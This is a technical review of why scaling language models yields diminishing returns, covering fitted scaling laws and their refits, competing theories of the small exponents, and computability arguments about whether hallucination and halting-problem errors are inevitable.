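# Why scaling yields diminishing returns in large language models: limits of computation, information capacity and training data

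## What scaling laws say and what diminishing returns means

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It takes in a passage as a sequence of tokens, usually words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. It computes these probabilities using numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the tokens that came next in the training text receive higher probabilities. Most current models are transformers, which are built around attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier tokens as it computes the next one.

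Researchers measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen by its loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. To calculate it, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually followed, change the sign, and average over all positions. The result is in units called nats. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token given a probability of one has a loss of zero. An average loss of 1.95 nats is about what a model would get by giving each of seven possible tokens an equal probability at every position.

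Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. With N parameters and D training tokens, compute is about 6ND, so doubling both the model and its training text quadruples it. The estimate leaves out the attention operations that increase with the length of the input, which are a small share of the total when inputs are short.

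### The law and where it came from

Earlier work had measured how loss falls with size, but the measurements that shaped the field came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss followed a power law in parameters, tokens and compute when the other two resources were not in short supply. Multiplying one resource by a fixed factor reduced the loss by a fixed factor. The scaling exponent, which sets the rate of this reduction, was 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute.

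These exponents are small. An exponent of 0.076 means that doubling the parameters reduces the loss by 5 percent. Going from one billion parameters to two gives that reduction, and so does going from 100 billion to 200 billion, which adds a hundred times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues also saw a sharper slowdown when they increased only the model's size or only the amount of training text, with gains soon becoming small. Their formulas had no term for a lower limit on the loss, although they remarked that it must flatten before it reaches zero.

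Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added that term. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss. E is the irreducible loss, what a perfect predictor would still pay because text is not fully predictable; Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the "entropy of natural text". A/N^a is the penalty for finite size, the gap between that perfect predictor and the best possible transformer with N parameters. B/D^b is the penalty for finite training, the further gap between that best transformer and the one that a single pass over D tokens actually produces. The last two terms together make up the excess loss, and they are all that more scale can reduce. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B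 = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The two groups disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They attributed much of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the model shrink during training. The earlier study had used the same schedule length for every run, which they said made short training look worse than it is. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a public collection of varied text, and did better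 on a large range of tasks.

### One example, worked through

At Chinchilla's size, the formula gives a parameter term of 0.083 and a data term of 0.163, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.247, or about 1.94. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by the square root of ten multiplies compute by ten, and doing this twice multiplies compute by a hundred.

| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Excess loss | Loss | Fall from the row above |
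|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 | |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 | 0.051 |

The second tenfold increase in compute requires ten times as much additional compute as the first but reduces the loss by less, 0.05 nats compared with 0.07. Each increase removes the same share of the remaining excess loss, 29 percent, so a hundredfold increase cuts the excess in half.

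With these constants, one percent more tokens would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.0005 nats and one percent more parameters would lower it by about 0.0003, so a shortage of text currently limits the model more than its size does. This is odd, because Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to tokens as the best available.

The oddity came from an error in the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published figure and fitted the same formula again, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The original optimizer had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. Rounding the original b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print also inflates the data term by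 about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The original constants imply that a model should see about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla and recommended by the other two methods in the 2022 paper. With the refitted constants, one percent more parameters would improve Chinchilla by almost exactly as much as one percent more data.

The example above gets the shape of the curve right, but its amounts are uncertain. The refit puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, close to the 1.94 from the original constants, but it raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and lowers the excess above the floor from 0.25 to 0.16. Under the refit, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.05 and the next by 0.035, both less than the 0.13 change in the floor.

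Developers have since gone well above 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model needs less inference compute, the arithmetic a trained model does to produce an answer, each time it is used. The training budget alone doesn't include this saving. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3, 20 for Chinchilla and about 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

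### How firm are the constants?

The formula does worst on lopsided runs of that sort. Because it adds two separate penalties, it assumes that the value of more text does not depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption at Meta on a new grid of 134 configurations with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, with a few larger runs held back. The additive formula gave constants in the familiar range (E = 1.75, a = 0.34 and b = 0.31), but it missed the loss of the largest held-back runs by 5 percent on average. For a loss near 2, that error is 0.1 nats, which is larger than the reduction in loss the table shows for a tenfold increase in compute.

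Their remedy is to raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which lets size and data interact:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k at about 0.31, the average error on those runs fell to 0.7 percent. The floor also fell, from 1.75 to 1.14. On a second, larger set of runs, it fell from 0.45 almost to zero. (Floors from different sets of runs are not directly comparable, since the loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it.) None of the runs comes near the point where the loss levels off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is floor and how much is a slowly shrinking penalty. Videau and colleagues therefore do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable.

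Forecasts also depend on which constants are chosen for the formula. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard procedure to fit the additive law to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. In forecasts at up to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between acceptable fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Only some of that spread comes from the standard procedure stopping short of the best fit. On synthetic data, two fits that were both within 1 percent of the best possible still disagreed 75-fold. A single set of constants is therefore useful for describing runs like those it was fitted to and for rough arithmetic, but it is a poor basis for predicting where the curve ends.

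### Three things that go by one name

People who say scaling has diminishing returns may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

Diminishing returns may mean that loss falls as a slow power law in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining excess loss, so each step takes ten times the compute and yields a smaller absolute gain, but improvement never stops. Measurements show this pattern most clearly.

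Diminishing returns may mean that the loss is approaching its floor, E, where more compute barely reduces it. A shortage of one resource can flatten the curve in a similar way much earlier. On the Hoffmann constants, a model with 8 billion parameters can never get below a loss of about 1.86, however much text it is trained on, because its parameter term stays at 0.17. A bigger model would lower that floor but not E. It can be hard to tell from a flattening curve alone whether the loss is nearing E or is limited by one resource.

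"Diminishing returns" may also refer to a hard limit, a failure that no amount of scale removes. The standard example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether that program will ever finish. A scaling law reveals almost nothing about limits of this sort, because the loss is an average over ordinary text, in which such questions are rare. The loss could keep falling smoothly while a model got some class of them wrong every time. Establishing a hard limit requires a proof about what a class of machines can do.

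### The dispute about the floor

Some critics call scaling unsustainable because of the resources it requires. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, start from the formula L = A/N^α, which has no minimum loss and where N can stand for data, parameters or compute. They use exponents of 0.05 to 0.10. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources. They compare this with the numerical methods physicists use to solve equations. A typical grid method has an exponent of 2 and halves its error with 1.4 times as many grid points. Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, have an exponent of about one half and need four times as many samples, which is already considered poor. Succi and colleagues do not say that progress stops. They reserve the word "wall" for a negative exponent, where more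 data makes a model worse, and they accept that nobody has seen one.

Succi and colleagues conclude that the low exponents are the relevant ones for large models, even though they may look like an artefact of curve fitting. A plain power law fitted to a curve that approaches a floor gives too low an exponent, and including the floor, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, raises it to about a third. Succi and colleagues call the floor a pedestal and define a running exponent, the percentage by which the total loss falls for each one percent increase in resources. The running exponent is close to a third while the loss above the pedestal is much larger than the pedestal, and it falls towards zero once the pedestal dominates. If the pedestal is only 1 percent of the starting loss, this change comes at about a million units of data, far below the scale of modern training. They therefore conclude that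 accounting for the pedestal does not improve the economics of scaling.

The algebra is correct. On the Hoffmann constants, the running exponent for compute at Chinchilla's size is under 0.02, even lower than the figures that Succi and colleagues object to. But the exponent tracks the total loss, and only part of that loss is the model's error. The loss is the entropy of the text plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones, and only the second part is error. The exact answer in a grid method has zero error, so an error that stays above zero on an ever finer grid is a defect of the method. With text, even a perfect predictor has a loss of E, just as the best possible predictor of a fair coin has a loss of 0.69 nats per toss. On this fit, no predictor could halve Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 0.97.

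For every method whose loss has a floor, the running exponent also falls towards zero as the loss nears that floor, however fast the method learns. This happens even when the excess loss has an exponent of 2, as good as the grid method's. Since we can't tell from the running exponent whether a method is learning slowly or has almost finished, we should judge methods by their excess loss.

That changes the amount of compute required more than the pattern of diminishing returns. Halving the excess takes about 100 times the compute on the Hoffmann constants and about 50 times on the refit. Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.050, applied to the total loss, would make the factor about a million. A factor of 50 to 100 for each halving is still large, and Succi and colleagues have good grounds for saying that further gains of this kind soon require very large amounts of compute.

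Judging models by excess loss is right in principle, but current estimates of the compute needed to reduce it vary widely. Nobody can observe excess loss directly. It is the measured loss minus a fitted floor, and the floor depends on the formula used. On the Meta grid, the additive fit implies that halving the excess takes about 70 times the compute. The coupled fit to the same runs, which has a lower floor and therefore a larger excess, implies roughly 700 times.

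None of this settles whether language models' particular errors would take a lot of resources to fix or are impossible to fix. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) traces five kinds of failure (invented facts, poor use of long inputs, faulty reasoning, unreliable document retrieval and misread images) to three constraints: some problems can't be solved by any algorithm, a model can hold only finite information, and there are too few examples to learn from. Testing this claim means checking whether each proof covers the failure it is meant to explain and whether the failure shrinks when the constraint is loosened.

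## Why the exponents are small

The fitted law describes how fast loss falls, but not why it falls at that rate. With exponents of about 0.3, halving the part of the loss due to finite model size or finite training data takes roughly ten times the parameters or the text. Textbook statistics would suggest a much faster fall. If a model has a fixed, finite number of unknowns, its error falls with the number of examples n as n^(-1/2) or n^(-1), depending on the measure of error. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) conjectures that exponents below one half require data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always more to learn.

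The theories differ on what a model has left to learn and why learning it takes so long. In most of them, the exponent comes from a property of the data, but in some recent work it comes from the network.

### Geometry of the data

A page of text or a photograph contains thousands of raw values, but they do not vary independently. Neural networks seem to compress such data onto a surface with far fewer dimensions, which researchers call the data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that d sets the exponent for model size. They treat the network as a way of approximating a smooth function by dividing the manifold into small cells:

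- If each cell has side s, filling d dimensions takes about s^(-d) cells. Each cell needs its own parameters, so N grows as s^(-d) and s shrinks as N^(-1/d).
- Networks built from ReLU units, a common and simple kind, compute functions made of flat pieces. A flat piece fitted to a smooth curve misses it by an amount proportional to s^2.
- Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the miss. The excess loss is therefore proportional to s^4, which is N^(-4/d).

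When d, the number of dimensions, is 4, doubling the parameters halves the excess loss. When d is 53, the exponent is about 0.075, and halving the excess loss takes 2^(53/4), or about 10,000, times the parameters. The derivation assumes unlimited data, so the limit comes from the number of parameters. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also attributes the exponent for training examples to d. In its experiments, that exponent stayed the same after the researchers merged the categories into broader ones, which suggests that it depends more on the shape of the inputs than on the task.

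Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula where they could control d. They built random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them, and estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points inside the students. The estimate was close to 4 divided by the measured exponent. When the teacher was a sum of one function of three inputs and another of six, the exponent matched the prediction for six inputs rather than nine, as the theory predicts for a network that can learn the two functions separately. The formula also fitted small image classifiers well.

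Language did not fit the formula 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured would require a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. This does not refute the theory, because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, and a network can learn a function with simple structure faster. Their method of estimating d is also reliable only up to about 20 dimensions. Points taken from one passage of 1,024 tokens gave a dimension of about 7, so text may have no single dimension.

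The mismatch grows when the fit includes the irreducible loss. The exponent of 0.34 fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues would require only 12 dimensions, but the measured number is 90 or more. With 90 dimensions, the theory guarantees an exponent of at least 0.044, which is true but does little to explain why the actual exponent is 0.34.

Succi and colleagues accept the geometric theory but expect a smaller exponent if the target function is rough. They multiply the exponent by a number h, which is 1 for a smooth function and about one third for the velocity of a turbulent fluid, giving 4h/d. If anything, this correction is too small, because linear pieces approximate such a rough function no better than constants do, and the cell argument then gives only 2h/d. But they give no value of h for language, and they present turbulence as an analogy.

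### A long tail of facts and skills

Dividing a smooth space into cells does not describe the learning of separate facts well, because a model cannot interpolate the capital of Chad from the capital of France. Hutter analysed the opposite extreme, a learner that memorises each item it has seen and fails on all others. Suppose that the r-th most common item appears with frequency proportional to r^-(1+a). Word frequencies follow a law of this form, known as Zipf's law.

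A model that can store only the K most common items fails on the rest. Their total frequency is the sum of r^-(1+a) over every rank r above K, which is proportional to K^-a.

A learner with unlimited capacity but only n examples fails on an item when none of the examples contained it. If p is the item's frequency, that happens with probability (1 - p)^n, so the total error is the sum of p(1 - p)^n over all items. Items with p above 1/n have probably appeared, so with these frequencies, n examples cover the items down to a rank of about n^(1/(1+a)). Substituting that rank for K gives an error of order n^(-a/(1+a)).

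Setting a at one third, close to the fitted exponent for parameters, gives these results:

| Number of items stored, or of examples seen | Error when storage is the limit | Error when examples are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| 1 million | 0.83% | 3.3% |
| 100 million | 0.18% | 1.0% |

Halving the error takes 8 times the storage or 16 times the examples. The factor is larger for examples because most of them repeat common items, so a million examples reliably cover only about the 12,000 most common items.

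The slowness comes entirely from the uneven frequencies. If a million items were equally common, a million examples would leave an error of 37 percent and ten million would leave 0.005 percent. Hutter also found that if frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, much faster than in most experiments. The formula is not specific to neural networks. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that it was also derived independently in a theory based on debugging, assembly and repair work.

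Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from memorised items to skills in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They call indivisible units of knowledge or skill "quanta" and assume that a network learns the most frequently used quanta first. If each quantum takes about the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters holds a number of quanta proportional to N, and its excess loss falls as N^-a.

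An artificial task with 500 subtasks shows that the mechanism can work. Each subtask asks whether a particular set of three bits out of 100 contains an odd number of ones, and the subtask frequencies follow a power law with a = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss over all subtasks fell as a smooth power law. A smooth loss curve can therefore result from many abrupt gains.

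Real language models only partly match this picture. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open models, and found that the loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes rather than just one. They suggest that predicting such a token depends on many quanta. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a suitable mixture of quanta could produce almost any curve. They also grouped Pythia's predictions into apparent skills and found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law consistent with the model-size exponent, though they call this result tentative.

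The relation between the two exponents is easier to check. The theory predicts that the data exponent equals a/(1+a), where a is the parameter exponent, so the data exponent should always be smaller. The original Chinchilla fit has a parameter exponent of 0.34, for which the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, close to the 0.28 found. But the data exponent is the larger one in two other fits. The corrected Chinchilla fit by Besiroglu and colleagues has 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, where the theory predicts 0.26, and Kaplan and colleagues found 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quanta model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, and proposes a variant, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal. The long tail is a good explanation of why returns diminish, but this simple version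 of the theory gets the exponents slightly wrong.

### How far back a model can make use of text

Hutter's items are independent, whereas each word in a text depends on the words before it. These dependencies need not produce a power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data generated by layers of hidden rules. The error on this data follows an S-shaped curve, and the amount of training data needed to reach the curve's turning point grows exponentially with the number of layers.

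Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from real text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their central quantity is the prediction horizon, n*(P), the number of preceding tokens that a model trained on P tokens can use. More training text lengthens the horizon, because a model needs enough examples to distinguish a weak dependence between distant words from coincidence. They then derive the exponent from two measurements of the text.

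One is the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart, meaning how much more or less often particular pairs occur at that distance than chance would produce. It falls as n^-β. The random error in estimating it from P tokens falls as P^(-1/2). The correlation stands out as long as n^-β is larger than P^(-1/2), which puts the horizon at

n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The other measurement is the uncertainty about the next token when the previous n tokens are known. As n grows, this uncertainty approaches a limit, and the gap shrinks as n^-γ. A model that uses everything within its horizon, and nothing beyond it, has an excess loss equal to the gap at n*(P). Substituting the horizon gives an excess proportional to P^(-γ/(2β)) when text is the scarce resource.

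Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities on TinyStories (short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText-103 (a set of Wikipedia articles). They then trained models on subsets of each dataset and compared the learning curves with the prediction.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent | Fitted data exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 0.177–0.195 from the first 5 points, 0.149–0.175 from the first 12 |
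| WikiText-103 | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 0.132–0.155 from the first 5 points, 0.147–0.161 from all 8 |

With these values, doubling the horizon on TinyStories takes 3.4 times as much text and removes only a fifth of the excess loss. Halving the excess loss takes roughly 40 times as much text on TinyStories and about 140 times as much on WikiText.

The agreement is impressive for a formula with no adjustable constants. In a further successful check, the loss curves for different distances n fell onto a single curve when rescaled using the measured γ and β. The one exception was models in the style of Llama, Meta's open family, whose curves lined up best with β at about 0.65, outside the measured range. That value would imply a data exponent of 0.25, but the overall loss still followed the predicted 0.185.

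The measurements depend more on the trained models than the formula implies. Nobody can count every possible sequence of preceding words, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, and their central estimate for WikiText is based on three points. They checked it with several architectures and got similar values. A more serious problem is that they obtained both γ and the observed learning exponent by fitting straight lines to the loss on logarithmic axes, without subtracting a floor. This treats both sides of the comparison alike, but it makes the exponents hard to compare with the 0.28 to 0.37 of the Chinchilla fits, which include a floor.

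The experiments were small. Most models had 98 million parameters, the largest GPT-2-style ones had 600 million, and the longest horizon was a few tens of tokens. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens and accept inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. A thousand times more text would lengthen a 30-token horizon to about 1,500 tokens at the TinyStories value of β. But the correlations in WikiText decay at a different rate after about 32 tokens, so the exponent measured over short distances may not hold over long ones.

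### Power laws that come from the network

Other explanations do not require a power law in the data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model represents more features than it has internal dimensions. A feature is anything the model keeps track of, such as a topic or a grammatical role, and the number of dimensions is the model's width, m. Because there are more features than dimensions, the directions that represent features must overlap, which is called superposition.

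Liu and colleagues found two cases in a toy model. If the network represents only the most common features, each in its own direction, the loss depends on how often the omitted features occur, as in the long-tail theory. If it represents all the features in overlapping directions, the loss comes from interference between them. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m across a wide range of feature frequencies. The four families of open models they examined fell into the second case.

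A different mechanism limits the speed of training. Transformers convert raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Putting nearly all the probability on one option requires scores that lie far apart. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, derive the consequence in terms of g, the typical size of the scores:

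- Once g is large, the remaining error comes from cases in which the two best options nearly tie. The share of such cases shrinks as 1/g, and so does the excess loss.
- Gradient descent changes g in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the slope of 1/g has size 1/g^2.
- A quantity that grows at a rate of 1/g^2 grows as the cube root of training time. The excess loss therefore falls as training time to the power of -1/3.

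A transformer uses softmax in both its attention and its output, and the derivation applies to any softmax that has to produce a sharply peaked result. In the Pythia models, the scores in some attention heads kept growing at close to the predicted rate late in training, while those at the output did not. The derivation treats training steps as the limiting resource and assumes plain gradient descent, where updates shrink along with the slope. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales its updates according to the recent size of the slope, so the derivation does not automatically apply to them.

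Liu and Gore (2026) combine these results in *Neural Scaling Universality* and add a term that falls as 1/depth, which they attribute to layers averaging out one another's errors. The parameter count N is proportional to width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the loss falls as N^(-1/3). When training uses each piece of text once, the number of steps is proportional to the amount of text, so the data exponent is also 1/3. With the best allocation of compute, the excess loss falls as compute^(-1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the compute. This is between the factors of 50 and 100 that the two sets of Chinchilla constants imply.

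The match is weaker evidence than it looks. For their main fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at one third, adjusted only the coefficients, and left out Chinchilla runs trained on too little text. They report that fits with free exponents also work well, but Mlodozeniec and Frei's search for alternative fits showed that runs of this kind are compatible with quite different constants. Liu and Gore present the fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

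A model's loss can follow a power law even when its training data contains none. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined at random by about 50,000 links. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law. The loss still followed one, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, and exponential curves fitted the results much worse. A simple program that counts how often each point follows each other point would have a data exponent of 1 on this task. The transformer learned more slowly, so the exponent must depend on the learner as well as the data.

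### Where the theories conflict

Some of these accounts can be true together. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a model that has both the geometric theory and the quanta theory as limiting cases. When several processes each reduce the loss at their own rate, the slowest eventually determines the exponent. But the claim that the statistics of the data determine the exponent is incompatible with Liu and Gore's claim that the statistics change only the coefficients.

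| Account | Scarce resource | Could better data raise the exponent? | Could a better architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Parameters, and examples in the extended version | Yes, if the data vary in fewer directions | Yes, if it finds a representation with fewer dimensions |
| Long tail | Storage or examples | Yes, if rare items become more common | Not by storing each item more cheaply |
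| Prediction horizon | Text | Yes, if γ rises or β falls | Possibly, if it detects long-range structure from less text |
| Superposition | Width | Mostly no | Possibly, if it avoids interference between features |
| Softmax | Training steps | Mostly no | Yes, if training no longer has to sharpen a softmax |

The direct test is to train the same architecture on texts with different statistics and see whether the exponent changes. Barkeshli and colleagues did this on a small scale by replacing web text with the output of simpler and simpler language models, down to one that predicts each token from only the previous one. The parameter exponent changed steadily as the text became simpler, contrary to the claim of fixed exponents. The data exponent hardly changed, as that claim predicts, but it was near 0.5 instead of one third.

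Cagnetta and colleagues' predictions for TinyStories and WikiText also differ by more than their error ranges, which supports the idea that the exponent depends partly on the data. But Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size, so two texts with the same exponent and different floors could appear to have different exponents. Determining whether the exponents really differ would require fits that allow for the floor and cover a wider range of sizes.

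Another experiment would distinguish a shortage of text from a shortage of training steps by training a model repeatedly on the same large and varied body of text. If softmax limits how fast the loss falls, further passes should keep lowering the loss much as new text does. If the prediction horizon is the limit, repetition should help far less, because repeated text adds no evidence about which distant words go together.

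The answer also affects how much curation can help. In the long-tail example, a million examples drawn at their natural frequencies left an error of 3.3 percent. If a curator could make every example teach a new item, starting with the items people need most often, a million examples would leave an error of 0.83 percent. The data exponent would rise from a/(1+a) to a, which here is from a quarter to a third. Curation could not raise it further, because each extra example would still add an item that people need less often than the last.

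## What more scale cannot compute

Theories of the scaling exponents explain how fast models improve, but not whether they face hard limits. Computability theory proves that no program can solve certain problems, even with unlimited time and memory. Circuit complexity adds proven limits specific to transformers, which compute each token with a fixed number of layers.

### The diagonal argument

Mohsin and colleagues base their claim that language models must invent facts partly on an argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). A hallucination usually means a fluent but false statement. In their proof, Xu and colleagues define it as any output that differs from the output of a function f, which stands for the truth.

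They treat each model as a program that gives one output for every input. They list the models as h0, h1, h2 and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all possible inputs as s0, s1, s2 and so on. Then they define f so that it differs from h0 on input s0, from h1 on s1, and so on down the diagonal:

| | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | **yes** | no | no |
| h1 | yes | **yes** | no |
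| h2 | no | no | **no** |
| f | no | no | yes |

If a program can generate a list of models, every model on that list is wrong at least once, whatever its size or training. One such list contains all programs that run in polynomial time, including current language models.

Theorem 1 of Mohsin and colleagues is the same result. Their proof starts from the false assumption that a program can list every computable model. If a program could, f would be computable, so f would appear on the list and have to differ from itself. The theorem still holds because its statement covers only lists that a program can generate.

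The theorem is true, but f has no connection with facts about the world. It is defined only by disagreeing with the listed models, so a different list gives a different f. Some program computes f without error, and adding that program to the list produces another f. The proof therefore doesn't identify a question that all models get wrong, and it gives no reason to think that the truth about history or chemistry resembles f. The lack of connection with facts is clearest in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which extends the argument to models that output probabilities. On the input matched with a given model, every answer counts as correct except that model's most probable one.

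### From one error to infinitely many

Both papers also prove that each model makes infinitely many errors, since a single guaranteed error per model would hardly matter. Xu and colleagues define f on input number k to differ from the outputs of models 1 through k on that input. Model number k is then wrong on input number k and on every later input. This requires many possible answers, because if the only answers were "yes" and "no", two models could give both, leaving none for f. It also makes f even less like real knowledge, because each listed model is right on at most a finite number of inputs, which is far worse than working models do on real questions.

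Theorem 2 of Mohsin and colleagues is meant to hold when there are only two possible answers. For input k, they reverse the answer of model k mod (k+1), the remainder when k is divided by k+1. Because k is smaller than k+1, the remainder is always k. They therefore reverse model 5's answer on input 5, for example, and never use the same model twice. The printed proof shows only one error per model, which Theorem 1 already established.

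The repair is simple. Instead of the remainder, take the model numbers from the sequence

0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, ...

in which each run is one longer than the last. Every number comes up infinitely often, so every model is wrong infinitely often, and two possible answers are enough.

A model can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong on only a tiny share of inputs. In the repaired construction, f reverses model 0 on 1,414 of the first million inputs, or 0.14 percent, and this share falls towards zero as the inputs continue. If the sequence instead had model 0 in every second place, model 1 in every fourth and model 2 in every eighth, model 0 would be wrong on at least half of all inputs. Either sequence proves the theorem, so the theorem implies nothing about the error rate.

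### The halting problem

The halting problem avoids the main weakness of the diagonal argument, because whether a program eventually stops does not depend on any list of models. Theorem 3 of Mohsin and colleagues states that a model that answers "yes" or "no" to every question of this kind makes infinitely many errors. Suppose a model made only 40 errors. A programmer could store the correct answers to those 40 questions in a table and use the model for all the others. The combination would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The same reasoning rules out any finite number of errors, and the proof is correct.

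The halting problem argument assumes that the model must answer "yes" or "no". *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) also considers testers that may answer "I don't know". One of them runs the given program for an enormous but fixed number of steps. It answers "yes" if the program stops, "no" if the program returns to an earlier state and will therefore loop forever, and "I don't know" otherwise. This tester is never wrong, but because the halting problem is undecidable, it must answer "I don't know" for infinitely many programs.

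No program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will terminate. This limit does not apply to a single question such as "Will this loop terminate?", contrary to what Mohsin and colleagues suggest, because a testing program can have the right answer stored in it. Valmari points out that although every tester has infinitely many hard cases, each of those cases can be solved by some other tester.

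How common the hard cases are depends on how one picks the programs. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) studied Turing machines, idealised computers with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In their version the tape has a left end, where the head starts, but no right end. For each internal state and symbol, a program specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

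In a random program with very many states, the first moves almost always lead to states the machine has not yet visited, so each move is equally likely to go left or right. About half of these programs send the head off the left end of the tape on the first move, and another eighth do so on the third. A random walk like this eventually falls off with probability one. So if we run each program for at most as many steps as it has states, we can tell whether it halts for a share of programs that approaches 100 percent as the number of states grows. Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge that the method fails when the tape has no ends, and they find the result's dependence on such a detail unsatisfactory.

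Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) obtained the opposite result for "optimal" programming languages in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*. In an optimal language, the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of characters longer than in any other language. Every algorithm for the halting problem then fails on a share of programs that stays above some positive number as programs get longer, even if the algorithm can make random choices.

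Everyday programming languages may not meet this condition, and small changes to a language can reverse the outcome. Valmari describes a version of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless its first half consists of spaces. This version can express everything that ordinary C++ can, but for nearly all its programs it is trivially easy to decide whether they halt. The share of hard cases among random programs therefore depends as much on the programming language as on the halting problem itself. Moreover, people don't ask language models about random programs.

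### Frequent errors and infinitely many errors

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) considers the probability of errors instead of their number. An infinite set of questions can have a very small combined probability. For example, if people ask question number i with probability 1/2^i, counting from 1, all the questions after the twentieth have a combined probability of about one in a million.

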